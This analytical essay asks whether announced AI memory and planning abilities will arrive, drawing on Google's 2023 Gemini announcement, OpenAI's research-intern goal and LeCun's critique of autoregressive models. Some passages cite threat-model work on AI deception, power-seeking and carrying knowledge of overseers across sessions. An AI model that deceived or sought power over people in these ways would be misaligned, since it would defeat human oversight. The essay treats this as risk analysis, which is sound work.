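# Announced AI capabilities: whether memory and planning should be expected to arrive, and whether their absence can keep AI safe

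## What Google announced in 2023, and what memory and planning mean

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, largely lacked memory and planning when they came into wide public use in late 2022 and 2023. An AI system has memory if it keeps information and uses it beyond a single session. It plans if it chooses a sequence of actions by their expected results and revises the sequence when something fails. In May 2023 Google announced that it was working towards both. The announcement raises the questions of whether an ability that a developer says it is building will arrive, and whether AI systems are safe while they lack it.

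### The announcement and the reactions to it

Google made the statement on 10 May 2023 at I/O, its yearly developer conference. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was there mainly to present PaLM 2, a language model Google was putting into more than 25 products, and he spent a few sentences on its successor, Gemini. In the published text of the keynote, Google (2023) described Gemini as still in training, multimodal (able to work with text, images and other media), efficient at using outside software tools, and "built to enable future innovations, like memory and planning". *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023), which Google posted the same day, has nearly the same sentence.

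Google described Gemini as "built to enable" memory and planning, which means only that somebody may later build them on the model, and it gave no date. Some of the trade press read this as a firmer commitment. The Decoder's *Google introduces PaLM-2 and confirms Project Gemini* said the model "will support planning and memory functions in the future". *Google Adds AI Inside and Out* (2023), a newsletter's account of the keynote, described Gemini only as a multimodal successor to PaLM 2 and did not mention memory or planning.

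Google gave more detail later in the year. In June Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Wired that Gemini would combine a language model with techniques from AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. The aim, according to VentureBeat's *More details emerge about Google DeepMind efforts to surpass ChatGPT*, was to give the system new planning and problem-solving abilities. Gemini came out in December, seven months after the keynote, but by Hassabis's account it still lacked planning. In an interview shortly before the launch, published in Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, he was asked whether Gemini could plan well enough to act as an agent, for instance by making reservations. He answered that the laboratory was "pushing hard on that", and Pichai added that "those are innovations to come". Hassabis also listed planning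 and longer context windows among the "critical capabilities that current systems don't have".

Within days of the keynote, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Google's phrase in *AI #11* (2023), an issue of his weekly newsletter, and wrote, "If that was what you were hoping for, great. It's coming." He added that readers who hoped AI would be safe because it would lack such capabilities should "either despair or find another hope". He gave no argument for either remark. *AI #11* also reported that Microsoft planned something similar, which would let its Bing chatbot use a person's chat history in later conversations.

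On LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, the discussion *Gemini will bring the next big timeline update* was about whether training on images and video would make models more intelligent. One participant said that programmers could already improve a language model a good deal, at least in some domains, with "scaffolding", meaning scripts that prompt the model repeatedly, have it reason in stages and connect it to outside tools. If that is right, announced capabilities such as memory and planning could arrive before the models they were announced for.

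### What the models of the time could do

The leading public model in May 2023 was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed it around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. The report also listed GPT-4's limits: it was not fully reliable, had a limited context window, and "does not learn from experience". A later history, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), credits OpenAI with setting a precedent by printing such limits next to the scores.

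The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) listed windows of 2,049 to 32,768 tokens for these models, or roughly 1,500 to 25,000 words, and called this a bottleneck for long documents and long conversations. A week after the keynote, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #12* that the AI company Anthropic had raised the window of its model Claude to 100,000 tokens, about 75,000 words. That is enough to hold a novel, but the text would still not carry over to the next session.

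OpenAI did not list planning among GPT-4's limits, but the model's scores on programming puzzles are weak evidence that it was one. On the practice site Leetcode, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. Hard problems of this type usually require working out several dependent steps before writing any code, but they are also hard for other reasons.

### Three forms of memory and two of planning

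One household task is enough to show how the forms differ. Suppose someone uses an AI assistant to arrange a birthday dinner for a friend, Ana, every year.

The host types that Ana cannot eat nuts, and ten minutes later the assistant suggests a menu without them. It can do this because the remark is still in the context window. People often call this memory, but it hardly qualifies under the definition above, because nothing outlasts the session unless another program stores it.

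A year later the host opens a new session, and the assistant again leaves out the nuts. This time it relies on stored notes with retrieval: it had saved the line "Ana: no nuts" to a file, and a search found the line and placed it in the context window. The model itself has not changed, and if the search misses the line, the assistant will suggest the walnut cake for Ana.

After hundreds of dinners, the assistant has become better at judging how much food fourteen people eat, and it has no note containing a rule for this. For that to happen, somebody must have changed the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds. Researchers call it continual learning when a model keeps improving like this after release and the improvement lasts. GPT-4 did not learn this way, which is what OpenAI meant by its remark about experience.

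Storing text instead of changing weights has practical drawbacks. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that learns by collecting short facts about its surroundings, without changing its weights. All of the facts must fit in the context window together with the recent history. The system can lose facts that still matter, either when newer ones push them out or when the model condenses the list. Its designers also acknowledge that it may learn more slowly, or reach a lower peak performance, than a system that adjusts its weights from experience.

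Planning also takes more than one form. The assistant can choose a series of steps within one answer, before any of them is carried out. Asked for a timetable, it works backwards from dinner at eight. The lamb must go in at half past five, so the oven must be free by then, so the cake has to be baked in the morning. The assistant can also carry the task through, changing the plan as things go wrong. Over a week it orders the food, learns that the butcher has no lamb, switches to chicken, moves the oven times, and writes to the guest who does not eat chicken. An AI system that works like this, taking many steps with tools and little human direction in between, is an agent.

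*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets a demanding standard for this second kind of planning. The paper came out of Google DeepMind and about a dozen other institutions in the same month as the keynote. It defines "long-horizon planning" as making plans of many interdependent steps, within and across many domains, and adapting them sensibly to unexpected obstacles or adversaries. The skill must also carry over to new settings without much trial and error.

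Shevlane and colleagues list long-horizon planning in that paper as one of nine dangerous capabilities, alongside deception, cyber-offence and acquiring weapons. Large harms take many steps and meet resistance, so a system that cannot keep to an aim past the first obstacle is unlikely to cause one by itself. Memory is not on the list, and they say that they left out many generically useful abilities. But their entry on deception includes keeping track of what one must withhold to maintain a lie, which over weeks requires some kind of record. Planning lets a system pursue an aim over many steps, and memory lets it carry that aim from one session to the next, along with whatever it has learned about the people overseeing it. Neither ability gives a system harmful aims. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish capability from propensity, the tendency to use a capability for harm, and recommend that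 developers test for both.

### When an ability counts as having arrived

"Arrive" can mean at least four things. Researchers may have shown an ability in a paper, under conditions they chose. A company may have shipped it as a feature that customers can use. The feature may have become reliable enough that people hand over work without checking each result. Or the system may do the work as well as a skilled person.

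The gaps between announcing a capability, shipping it and making it reliable can be large. The developer Simon Willison (2026) avoids writing about products that companies announce as "coming soon" because he has seen previews that did not match what the public later got. The gap between shipping and reliability exists partly because errors compound over many steps. If a system gets each of a task's *n* steps right with independent probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. Raising the success rate of such a task from 50% to 80% requires cutting the error rate per step by about two-thirds, from roughly 0.7% to 0.2%. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will succeed more often than this formula predicts.

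For this reason, forecasters attach a success rate to a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projected that systems would reach two-week tasks at 50% reliability around the start of 2028. Such a system would still fail about half of these tasks, so few employers would call it reliable, though most researchers would consider it remarkable.

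A claim that an AI matches a skilled person also needs to specify the domain. In 2016, AlphaGo could plan better than a champion, but only at Go. GPT-4 matched good candidates on the bar exam, but running a lawsuit requires more than that exam tests.

People can therefore agree on every fact and still appear to disagree. At the end of 2023, for example, one observer might say that language models can plan, citing Tree of Thoughts, a research method in which a model explores several lines of reasoning and backtracks from the bad ones. The LessWrong commenter had already cited this method for large gains in logical reasoning. Another observer might say that they can't plan, citing Hassabis, who called planning something that current systems lack. The first means that researchers have demonstrated planning, while the second means that no product does it dependably. They really disagree only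 if they settle on one sense of "planning" and one domain and still expect different results.

### The forecast and the safety claim

Mowshowitz's two remarks concern two separate disputed claims, a forecast and a safety claim. The forecast is that memory and planning will arrive in frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. The safety claim is that a system is safe because it lacks these abilities. This is an inability argument, which holds that a system cannot cause a harm because it lacks something it would need to do so.

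Mowshowitz dismissed the hope that AI will stay safe because it will continue to lack memory and planning. This hope depends on both the claim that AI won't gain these capabilities and the claim that their absence keeps it safe, so an opponent has to refute only one of them.

Whether the forecast is true does not settle whether the safety claim is true, or vice versa. If the forecast is true, the safety claim might still hold for every system built before the abilities arrive. A chatbot that cannot carry a task from one day to the next will not run a months-long fraud by itself, even if its successor could. If the forecast is false and no model ever gains either ability, the safety claim might still fail. Shevlane and colleagues point out that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks. Somebody preparing an attack can already remember and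 plan, and may want only the chemistry from the model.

The forecast also implies that the abilities will arrive whether or not anyone has finished making them safe. A forecaster can hold this view and still accept that a technical dead end, a shortage of computer chips or a law could stop them from arriving.

Google said Gemini would become available once it had been "rigorously tested for safety", and it partly acted on that condition. Platformer reported that in December 2023 the company released the smaller versions of Gemini but held back Ultra, the largest, until the following year to complete its trust and safety testing. This delayed one model by months. Shevlane and colleagues went further, saying that worrying test results should lead a developer to delay a planned training run or pause one already under way. If a developer followed this advice, "regardless" would be false for its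 own models, though not for those of its competitors.

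## The case that capabilities under development will arrive

Mowshowitz gave no argument for his forecast that memory and planning were coming, but other writers have supplied most of one. It has five premises:

1. A developer is spending heavily on the ability.
2. The ability is worth money.
3. Rival developers want it too.
4. Working parts of it already exist.
5. No known barrier blocks every route to it.

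If all five hold, the ability will probably appear in some frontier model, though which model and in which year remain uncertain. Google could fail at memory, and the forecast would still come true if OpenAI or Anthropic succeeded.

### Spending

Developers spend a great deal, but they seldom publish what they spend on a single ability. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported that OpenAI aims to automate AI research and plans for $1.4 trillion worth of computing power. That sum covers all of OpenAI's computing. It suggests that the company expects to have the means to pursue memory and planning, but it doesn't show how much the company will devote to either.

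Money doesn't guarantee a finished product, either. Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan (2004), in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?*, cite a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects, all of which had budgets. Of these, 84% did not finish on time, on budget or with all their features, and companies cancelled more than 30%.

### Demand for memory and planning

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd (2025) makes the case for memory by comparing AI that lacks it to an employee who has plenty of knowledge and skill but cannot form new memories because of a rare kind of brain damage. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) This employee could do simple office work by following written instructions, but almost every job has details that nobody writes down.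 A normal data entry clerk soon learns which errors are common, and needs to be told only once to check that two fields aren't reversed. The manager of a clerk without memory has to keep adding to the instructions instead. Herd writes that people who build AI agents work this way and reportedly find it as maddening as that manager would.

A lack of memory also wastes computing power. If a model works out how to do something difficult and then forgets it, the customer pays for the same reasoning next time, and the model may not succeed again.

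The comparison is weaker than it looks because long instructions are much less of a burden for a model, which can take in a 75,000-word manual at the start of every session, than for a person with amnesia, who reads slowly. Herd acknowledges that agents do surprisingly well with only the context window, but adds that the tasks researchers use to measure this may happen to need little memory. Demand for memory is therefore probably strongest where an assistant does the same job for the same people month after month, and weaker for single tasks. Herd's main concern is that memory may also change what a model in effect aims at. He thinks the open questions are how soon developers will add memory and how much it will help, more than whether they will add it.

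For planning, the argument from demand is older. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but leaves the driving to a person. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen replied that such "tools" would lose out to "agents", which take the actions themselves.

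Part of Gwern's argument is about speed. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. The better the software gets, the more a firm gains by removing the overseer. Gwern describes this happening in chess contests between teams that combined people and programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

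Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a hard case and when to consult a database should get better results than one that takes whatever it is given. AlphaGo, for example, reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, but became better than any human only after playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to act as a tool and only report its answer.

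The proof holds for the best possible performance, given enough training data, but customers also care about price and risk, so someone who wants directions to the airport may not want to buy a self-driving car. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train. He also refers readers to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will still win economically.

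In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, engineering or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, and understand what they could do with more power over people. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance that, if so, there would be strong incentives to build them. Multiplying the two gives a 52% chance of both. Because these systems do much more than plan, the probability for planning alone should be higher.

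Most of Carlsmith's 80% comes from the usefulness of planning. Creating a profitable product or running an experiment means choosing actions by their likely results, often with little room for trial and error, and a system that can't do this will be of limited help. He also gives some weight to two other possibilities: training a planner might be the cheapest way to get a system that picks up new tasks quickly, or planning might develop in sufficiently capable systems even if nobody wants it. He counts both as "incentives", in the sense that people who want tables have an incentive to make flammable ones if the cheapest wood is flammable.

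The other 20% is mainly the chance that planning is less necessary than it seems. People often assume that a machine will need some ability for a task because humans use it, and Carlsmith thinks such claims have a poor record. In 2021, it was unclear whether the programs that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft planned at all, though one might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning. Carlsmith also considers replacing a company's chief executive with specialised systems that would separately propose strategies, forecast earnings, predict whether a panel of judges would find a strategy legal and ethical, and divide up the work. This changes the forecast less than it first appears to, because Carlsmith counts the whole arrangement as a planner even if none of its parts is one.

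Demand can also fall short of what sellers expect. Salesforce, which makes business software, aimed to have one billion AI agents deployed by the end of 2025. According to TechTarget, only 6% of Salesforce's customers were on paid plans for its agent platform by early 2026. Businesses may still have a use for agents, since TechTarget attributes the wider gap between what vendors promise and what customers use to products that don't work at scale, change too fast or cost too much. Forecasts based on demand need to account for this, because customers who want an ability that works at a price they can pay won't necessarily pay for an early version that doesn't.

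### Rivals and working parts

In May 2023, Google wanted to add memory to its AI, and Microsoft was planning to let Bing draw on old conversations. Companies have competed just as openly over agents. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI companies try to build agents because their users want them. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a non-commercial reason to expect people to make agents anyway, which is that machine-learning researchers love making things.

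Rivalry makes it more likely that somebody will build the ability, but it also makes each announcement less trustworthy. Wu and his co-authors, who studied the computer and telecommunications industries, expected products to arrive later when companies had announced them to pre-empt or answer a competitor. A company in a hurry may announce something it has barely designed, and it has less reason to finish on time once the threat has passed. They cite earlier research in which about a quarter of announcements responded to a competitor's announcement or launch. Google's keynote came less than six months after the release of ChatGPT and two months after GPT-4, so it may well belong in this group. Wu and his co-authors also expected dominant companies to be late less often, because they have a reputation to protect and regulators watching them, as Google does.

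There is better evidence that components of these capabilities already work. Herd lists three kinds of memory system that developers had built by 2025. One summarises the state of a task so that it fits in the context window, another stores and retrieves notes, and the third uses fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. Herd saw no obvious roadblocks to any of them and no need for breakthroughs. S&P Global (2026) describes a newer method, TTT-E2E, that updates a model's weights during use, whereas most products keep them fixed. For planning, Carlsmith points to AlphaGo and to MuZero, a later program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves.

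But working components do not always combine into a capable system. MuZero plans well in chess, Go and Atari games, and it would be no use for arranging Ana's birthday dinner. Herd reports that retrieval systems often fail to find the most relevant note, and that fine-tuning takes time and has made models forget things they knew, though he thinks both problems have promising solutions. He had more doubt about the agents. In the projects he knew of, developers decided what an agent should learn because the agents were not yet competent enough to manage their own memories. If he was right, memory depended on better agents, even though the storage already worked. So premises that look separate in the list can depend on one another.

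### Barriers that all developers share

The premise that no barrier blocks every route matters more than the others, as a calculation shows. Suppose that five developers are each trying to build reliable memory by some date, that each has a 50% chance of success, and that the chances are independent. The probability that all five fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 97%.

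Now add a 30% chance of some obstacle that would stop all five. The coin tosses matter only in the remaining 70% of cases, so the chance of at least one success is 0.7 × 0.97, or 68%. In general, if *b* is the probability of a shared barrier, *n* the number of developers and *p* each one's chance when there is no barrier, then

P(at least one succeeds) = (1 − *b*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the chance of a shared barrier. Changing them one at a time shows which of them matter:

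| Developers | Each one's chance without a barrier | Chance of a shared barrier | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 30% | 68% |
| 10 | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 47% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 87% |

Doubling the number of developers adds only two percentage points, and so does making each of them much more capable, because the result can never exceed 1 − *b*. Cutting the chance of a shared barrier from 30% to 10% adds nineteen points. Each developer's chance of success matters a good deal when it is low, as the fourth row shows, but much less once several developers have an even chance.

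The barrier lowers the chance of at least one success even if it doesn't reduce each developer's chance from 50% to 35%, because it makes the developers tend to fail together. Suppose each developer's overall chance stays at 50%, so that it is about 71% when there is no barrier. The chance of at least one success is still only 70%.

The leading companies could fail together for several reasons. They train similar neural networks on similar text and depend on a few makers of advanced chips. A law, or an agreement among them to leave the ability out, would also affect them all. A commenter on Herd's essay suggested a shared technical obstacle. Released models have frozen weights, and the commenter considered what they pick up within the context window far too weak a substitute for continual learning. Every developer that sells frozen models has this problem. The commenter did not think it was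 permanent, and said missing memory was probably the only thing keeping current models from being something like a remote worker.

People who disagree about whether memory and planning will arrive therefore need to ask whether the methods that Google and OpenAI both use can produce these abilities and, if not, whether anybody is pursuing another method. They will learn little by arguing over which company is better placed.

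### OpenAI's research intern

An announcement strengthens this argument only if announced abilities tend to arrive. Most announcements, like Google's, are hard to check because they don't include a date, but OpenAI gave one.

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. In a written summary, he warned that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal". Press coverage left out some of these hedges. The Information, for example, called the timeline a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

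In March 2026, Pachocki described the planned intern as a system that people could give tasks that would take a person a few days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. He said that experiments that had once taken him a week of coding now took AI a weekend, but that he would not yet let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". By then OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. Pachocki's description in March did not specify that the tasks are well defined or that a person directs the work. Both conditions are reasonable for an intern, but they make the goal easier to meet.

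Much of OpenAI's published data covers how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents ran for a combined 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, they had run for less time than the humans worked. The median researcher by usage was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Researchers posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours for such questions.

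Heavy use is good evidence that researchers find the agents worth using, but it doesn't measure how well the agents do the work. An agent that runs all night and produces nothing still adds to the 3.1 workdays. Each researcher was also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot too.

OpenAI used an AI system to classify the tasks researchers gave to agents as successes or failures, counting only tasks whose outcome it could check. It also estimated how long each task would have taken a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty. But agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. Of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention.

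The definition mentions tasks of a few days, but four to eight hours is at most one working day. If agents usually needed help with the shorter tasks, they probably needed at least as much with the longer ones. Needing help is compatible with working "under human direction", and human interns need it too. But OpenAI didn't specify a required success rate, so outsiders can't tell by how much the system passed.

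OpenAI set the goal, defined it, chose the measures and judged the result, so Fortune (2026) reported that the company had met the goal "according to its own metrics". Another judgement came from Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, who told The Information in July that he would choose the model GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

This seems to count as an announced capability that arrived on time, in the form of a system that people use every day for real work. It is weaker evidence that the system is reliable without supervision. The result for planning is mixed. Carrying out a research task of several hours takes some planning and recovery from errors, but people still decided what OpenAI should research, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The goal for March 2028, an automated AI researcher, will be a harder test if OpenAI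 defines it as Pachocki did in March, as a system that tackles complex problems independently.

### Promises that came late or fell short

Announcements that turned out worse are just as easy to find. When Google launched Gemini in December 2023, it published a video in which the model appeared to chat with a person about drawings and objects as they came into view. Google had prompted the model with still images and written text, then edited the result to look like a live conversation. The model could give roughly those answers, but nobody could use it as the video suggested.

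Apple's case is more closely related to memory. In June 2024 the company presented a version of its assistant Siri that would draw on a person's messages, emails and calendar and act across apps. It advertised these features, then postponed them in March 2025.

Self-driving cars are the best-known example. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in 2019 that the company would have a million robotaxis on the road within about a year, but it did not. Theo Wayt's *How Elon Musk’s Promises for Self-Driving, AI and Robots Clashed With Reality* places such statements in a long record of aggressive public deadlines. Yet Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. A more modest forecast, that some company would run driverless taxis within a few years, would have been right.

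Older software has a similar record. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 123 important software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, 47% of which were more than three months late. Redmond magazine's *Microsoft Math* (2005) reviewed Microsoft's announcements back to 1983 and found that, on average, its desktop operating systems shipped 10 months late and its server systems just over a year late. Windows 95 was 14 months late. These delays are long for customers but make little difference to a forecast about the next decade.

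Announced AI abilities may arrive less reliably than announced operating systems, because Microsoft knew in 1994 that an operating system could be built. Nobody had built a robotaxi or an AI research intern when Musk and OpenAI announced them, and a delay in such a project can mean that the method doesn't work.

### What a fair sample would contain

The examples so far do not give a success rate, because people remember announcements that failed spectacularly and developers publicise the goals they meet. A fair sample would start from a list drawn up before the results were known, such as every ability that five named developers said in a given year they were building.

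*Microsoft Math* comes closer to this than most, because it covers one company's record over two decades instead of a handful of famous cases. But an average delay can include only products that shipped, so it leaves out any projects Microsoft abandoned, which are the most important kind of failure for a forecaster.

The list would also need criteria written beforehand. *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of one person's forecasts for the year on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example. The forecasts included a low and a high standard for each ability. For mathematics, the low standard was solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. For games, the high standard was an original text adventure, made from a one-paragraph prompt, with at least ten hours of play that the forecaster considered as good as a particular human-made game. Standards like these prevent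 developers from counting a crude version as a success and critics from changing the criteria later.

Even a complete list of announcements would omit the products that companies develop without announcing. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, a mathematical analysis of product announcements, distinguishes companies that do this from companies that announce products they are not really developing and companies that announce their plans truthfully. To test whether announcements predict arrival, a forecaster therefore has to compare announced abilities with similar ones that nobody announced. If both arrive equally often, the announcements did not help predict arrival, and the abilities arrived because of the spending and demand behind them.

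The same analysis gives a reason to take some announcements seriously. It finds that an established company can do best by telling the truth, even if it would face no penalty for lying, provided that it can forecast its market well and that announcing brings it large benefits with customers. In practice, companies often do face a penalty. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 101 companies that missed their launch dates lost an average of 5.25% of their market value when they announced the delay. Google did not risk this kind of loss when it said that Gemini was built to enable future innovations, because it gave no date.

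Nobody seems to have compiled such a sample for AI. Until somebody does, forecasters should give some weight to announcements that include a date and a definition, but little to others beyond what they can already infer from the developer's spending and its rivals. They should also expect dates to slip and the first version to do less than the announcement implied.

### The growth that this argument assumes

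People who argue this way usually expect abilities to develop gradually. An ability first appears in a crude form that helps with a few tasks. Customers pay for it, the developer improves it, and after several versions it becomes reliable enough to trust with more. Herd expects memory to improve this way alongside agents' other abilities, and says the speed is not central to his argument. Delays fit this view well, since they postpone an ability by months or years without stopping it.

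A sudden jump would also fit the forecast, but it would bring the ability sooner and leave less time to prepare. The forecast would be wrong if every developer and every method plateaued below the level at which the ability is useful.

The example of the five developers shows roughly when a forecaster should suspect a shared barrier. Suppose again that the initial chance of one is 30%. If one developer fails by the date, that chance rises to 46%. If all five fail, it rises to 93%, while a single success reduces it to zero. By this reckoning, Gemini's lack of planning at the end of 2023 was only modest evidence against the forecast, and weaker still because Google had set no deadline. Five well-funded developers stuck at the same point for years would be strong evidence. Such a long stall would also weaken the premise about spending, because investors would eventually stop paying for an ability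 that nobody had sold.

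## The case that language models will not gain them

Most people who doubt that language models will gain memory and planning point to a barrier that the leading developers share, since they all build the same kind of model. But the doubters disagree about how far the barrier extends, and "AI can't plan" can mean at least three things:

- Language models cannot plan or remember, because of the way they work.
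- Language models could do both, but not soon.
- No AI system of any kind will do both.

In December 2023, days before Google launched Gemini, Willison (2023) quoted Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, as saying that language models "aren't going to make it" and that you could "really see missing" "this planning piece". Howard's examples were stacking puzzles and graph colouring, in which neighbouring points must have different colours. Both require trying something and going back when it fails. He said models failed at them "terribly" unless the puzzle resembled something in their training.

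Howard was talking about the models of the day rather than AI in general. He immediately went on to suggest Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project, as a possible solution. Nine months later OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering and can abandon an approach that isn't working.

### LeCun's argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta until late 2025, has made the best-known argument that language models are limited by their design. They are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. If every new token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, the formula given earlier for tasks of many steps.

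LeCun qualified the argument with the phrase "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site that reported on his slides for a seminar at New York University. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces a Twitter thread in which he also made the argument. He wrote that training can make *e* smaller but can't eliminate the problem, and that a solution would need models that are no longer autoregressive.

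If *e* is 1%, an output of 500 steps is correct only 0.7% of the time. The usual reply is that a model can notice its mistakes and repair them. If it writes "17 × 24 is 398, no, 408", it has left the set of correct answers and come back. Let *r* be the share of errors that it repairs. The chance of success is then (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ, and with *e* still at 1% this gives:

| Share of errors the model repairs | Success over 500 steps | Success over 5,000 steps |
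|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

Repairing nine errors in ten therefore turns near-certain failure into better-than-even odds. But LeCun is still right that success falls exponentially with task length. If the task becomes ten times longer, success falls back to 0.7%, and the model must repair 99 errors in 100 to get back to 61%. For an even chance of success, the rate of unrepaired errors must stay below about 0.7/*n*. The formula doesn't show whether developers can reduce that rate as fast as people ask for longer tasks.

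This reply rejects the assumption that errors are permanent. The assumption that they are independent is also doubtful. If nine in ten 500-token answers contain no errors and the tenth contains fifty, the average error rate is 1% per token, yet 90% of the answers are correct. In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked LeCun whether a model's training might pull it back towards the truth. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in that interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

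Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra of LeCun's argument that errors compound exponentially, but treats whether it describes real language models as an experimental question. If a formula that allows for recovery from errors fits the data better, Miranda writes, LeCun's argument "is false as a model of the system we actually run".

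Recent work in mathematics suggests that errors can be caught during long runs. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. Even at one token a second, 88 hours comes to about 317,000 tokens. If no errors were repaired, the model would need to make fewer than one error in about 460,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting them all right. The run may have included parallel attempts and many dead ends, so it doesn't reveal the model's error rate, but the result is hard to explain unless something was catching the errors.

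LeCun's argument implies that language models will keep improving at short outputs but plateau at long ones. Time horizons that keep lengthening at a fixed success rate would count against it. The argument would gain support if several developers failed for years to lengthen them, especially if their models kept improving at short tasks.

### LeCun's alternative

A system could avoid committing to one token after another by judging a complete answer at once. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) describes one such method, which gives each complete answer a single score. An early mistake then can't carry over into later tokens, but turning the scores into probabilities requires a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 500-token answers has about 2,350 digits.

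LeCun's own project uses world models, which predict what will happen if the system takes a given action. Fortune (2025) reported in December that he was raising money for Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. AMI Labs says on its website that its systems will "have persistent memory" and "can reason and plan", nearly the same two abilities that Google mentioned in 2023. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun was still calling large language models a dead end at a conference in July 2026.

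In the published research, such a system compresses a camera image into a list of numbers, then learns to predict the next list from the current one and an action. To plan, it predicts the results of different sequences of actions and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026), which LeCun co-authored, stacks several of these models. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" has to cross a maze. The top level plans furthest ahead, using the ant's location but not the position of its legs. It sets an intermediate place to reach, the level below plans how to get there, and the bottom level moves the legs. With three levels the ant reached its goal 73% of the time, compared with 18% for a single level, and planning took less computing. A fourth level lowered success to 63%. In another task, pushing a T-shaped block,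 three levels did badly, probably because the training recordings were too short. Zhang and colleagues also used video of real robots, but they only compared plans with the recordings and did not have a robot carry them out.

World models, like language models, usually stop changing after training. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), another paper that LeCun co-wrote, describes a system that keeps learning as it acts. It takes an action, compares the result with its prediction, adjusts some of its weights slightly, and plans again. This nearly doubled its success at pushing blocks of shapes that were not in its training data. But it starts each episode from the same original model, so it has no memory of the last one.

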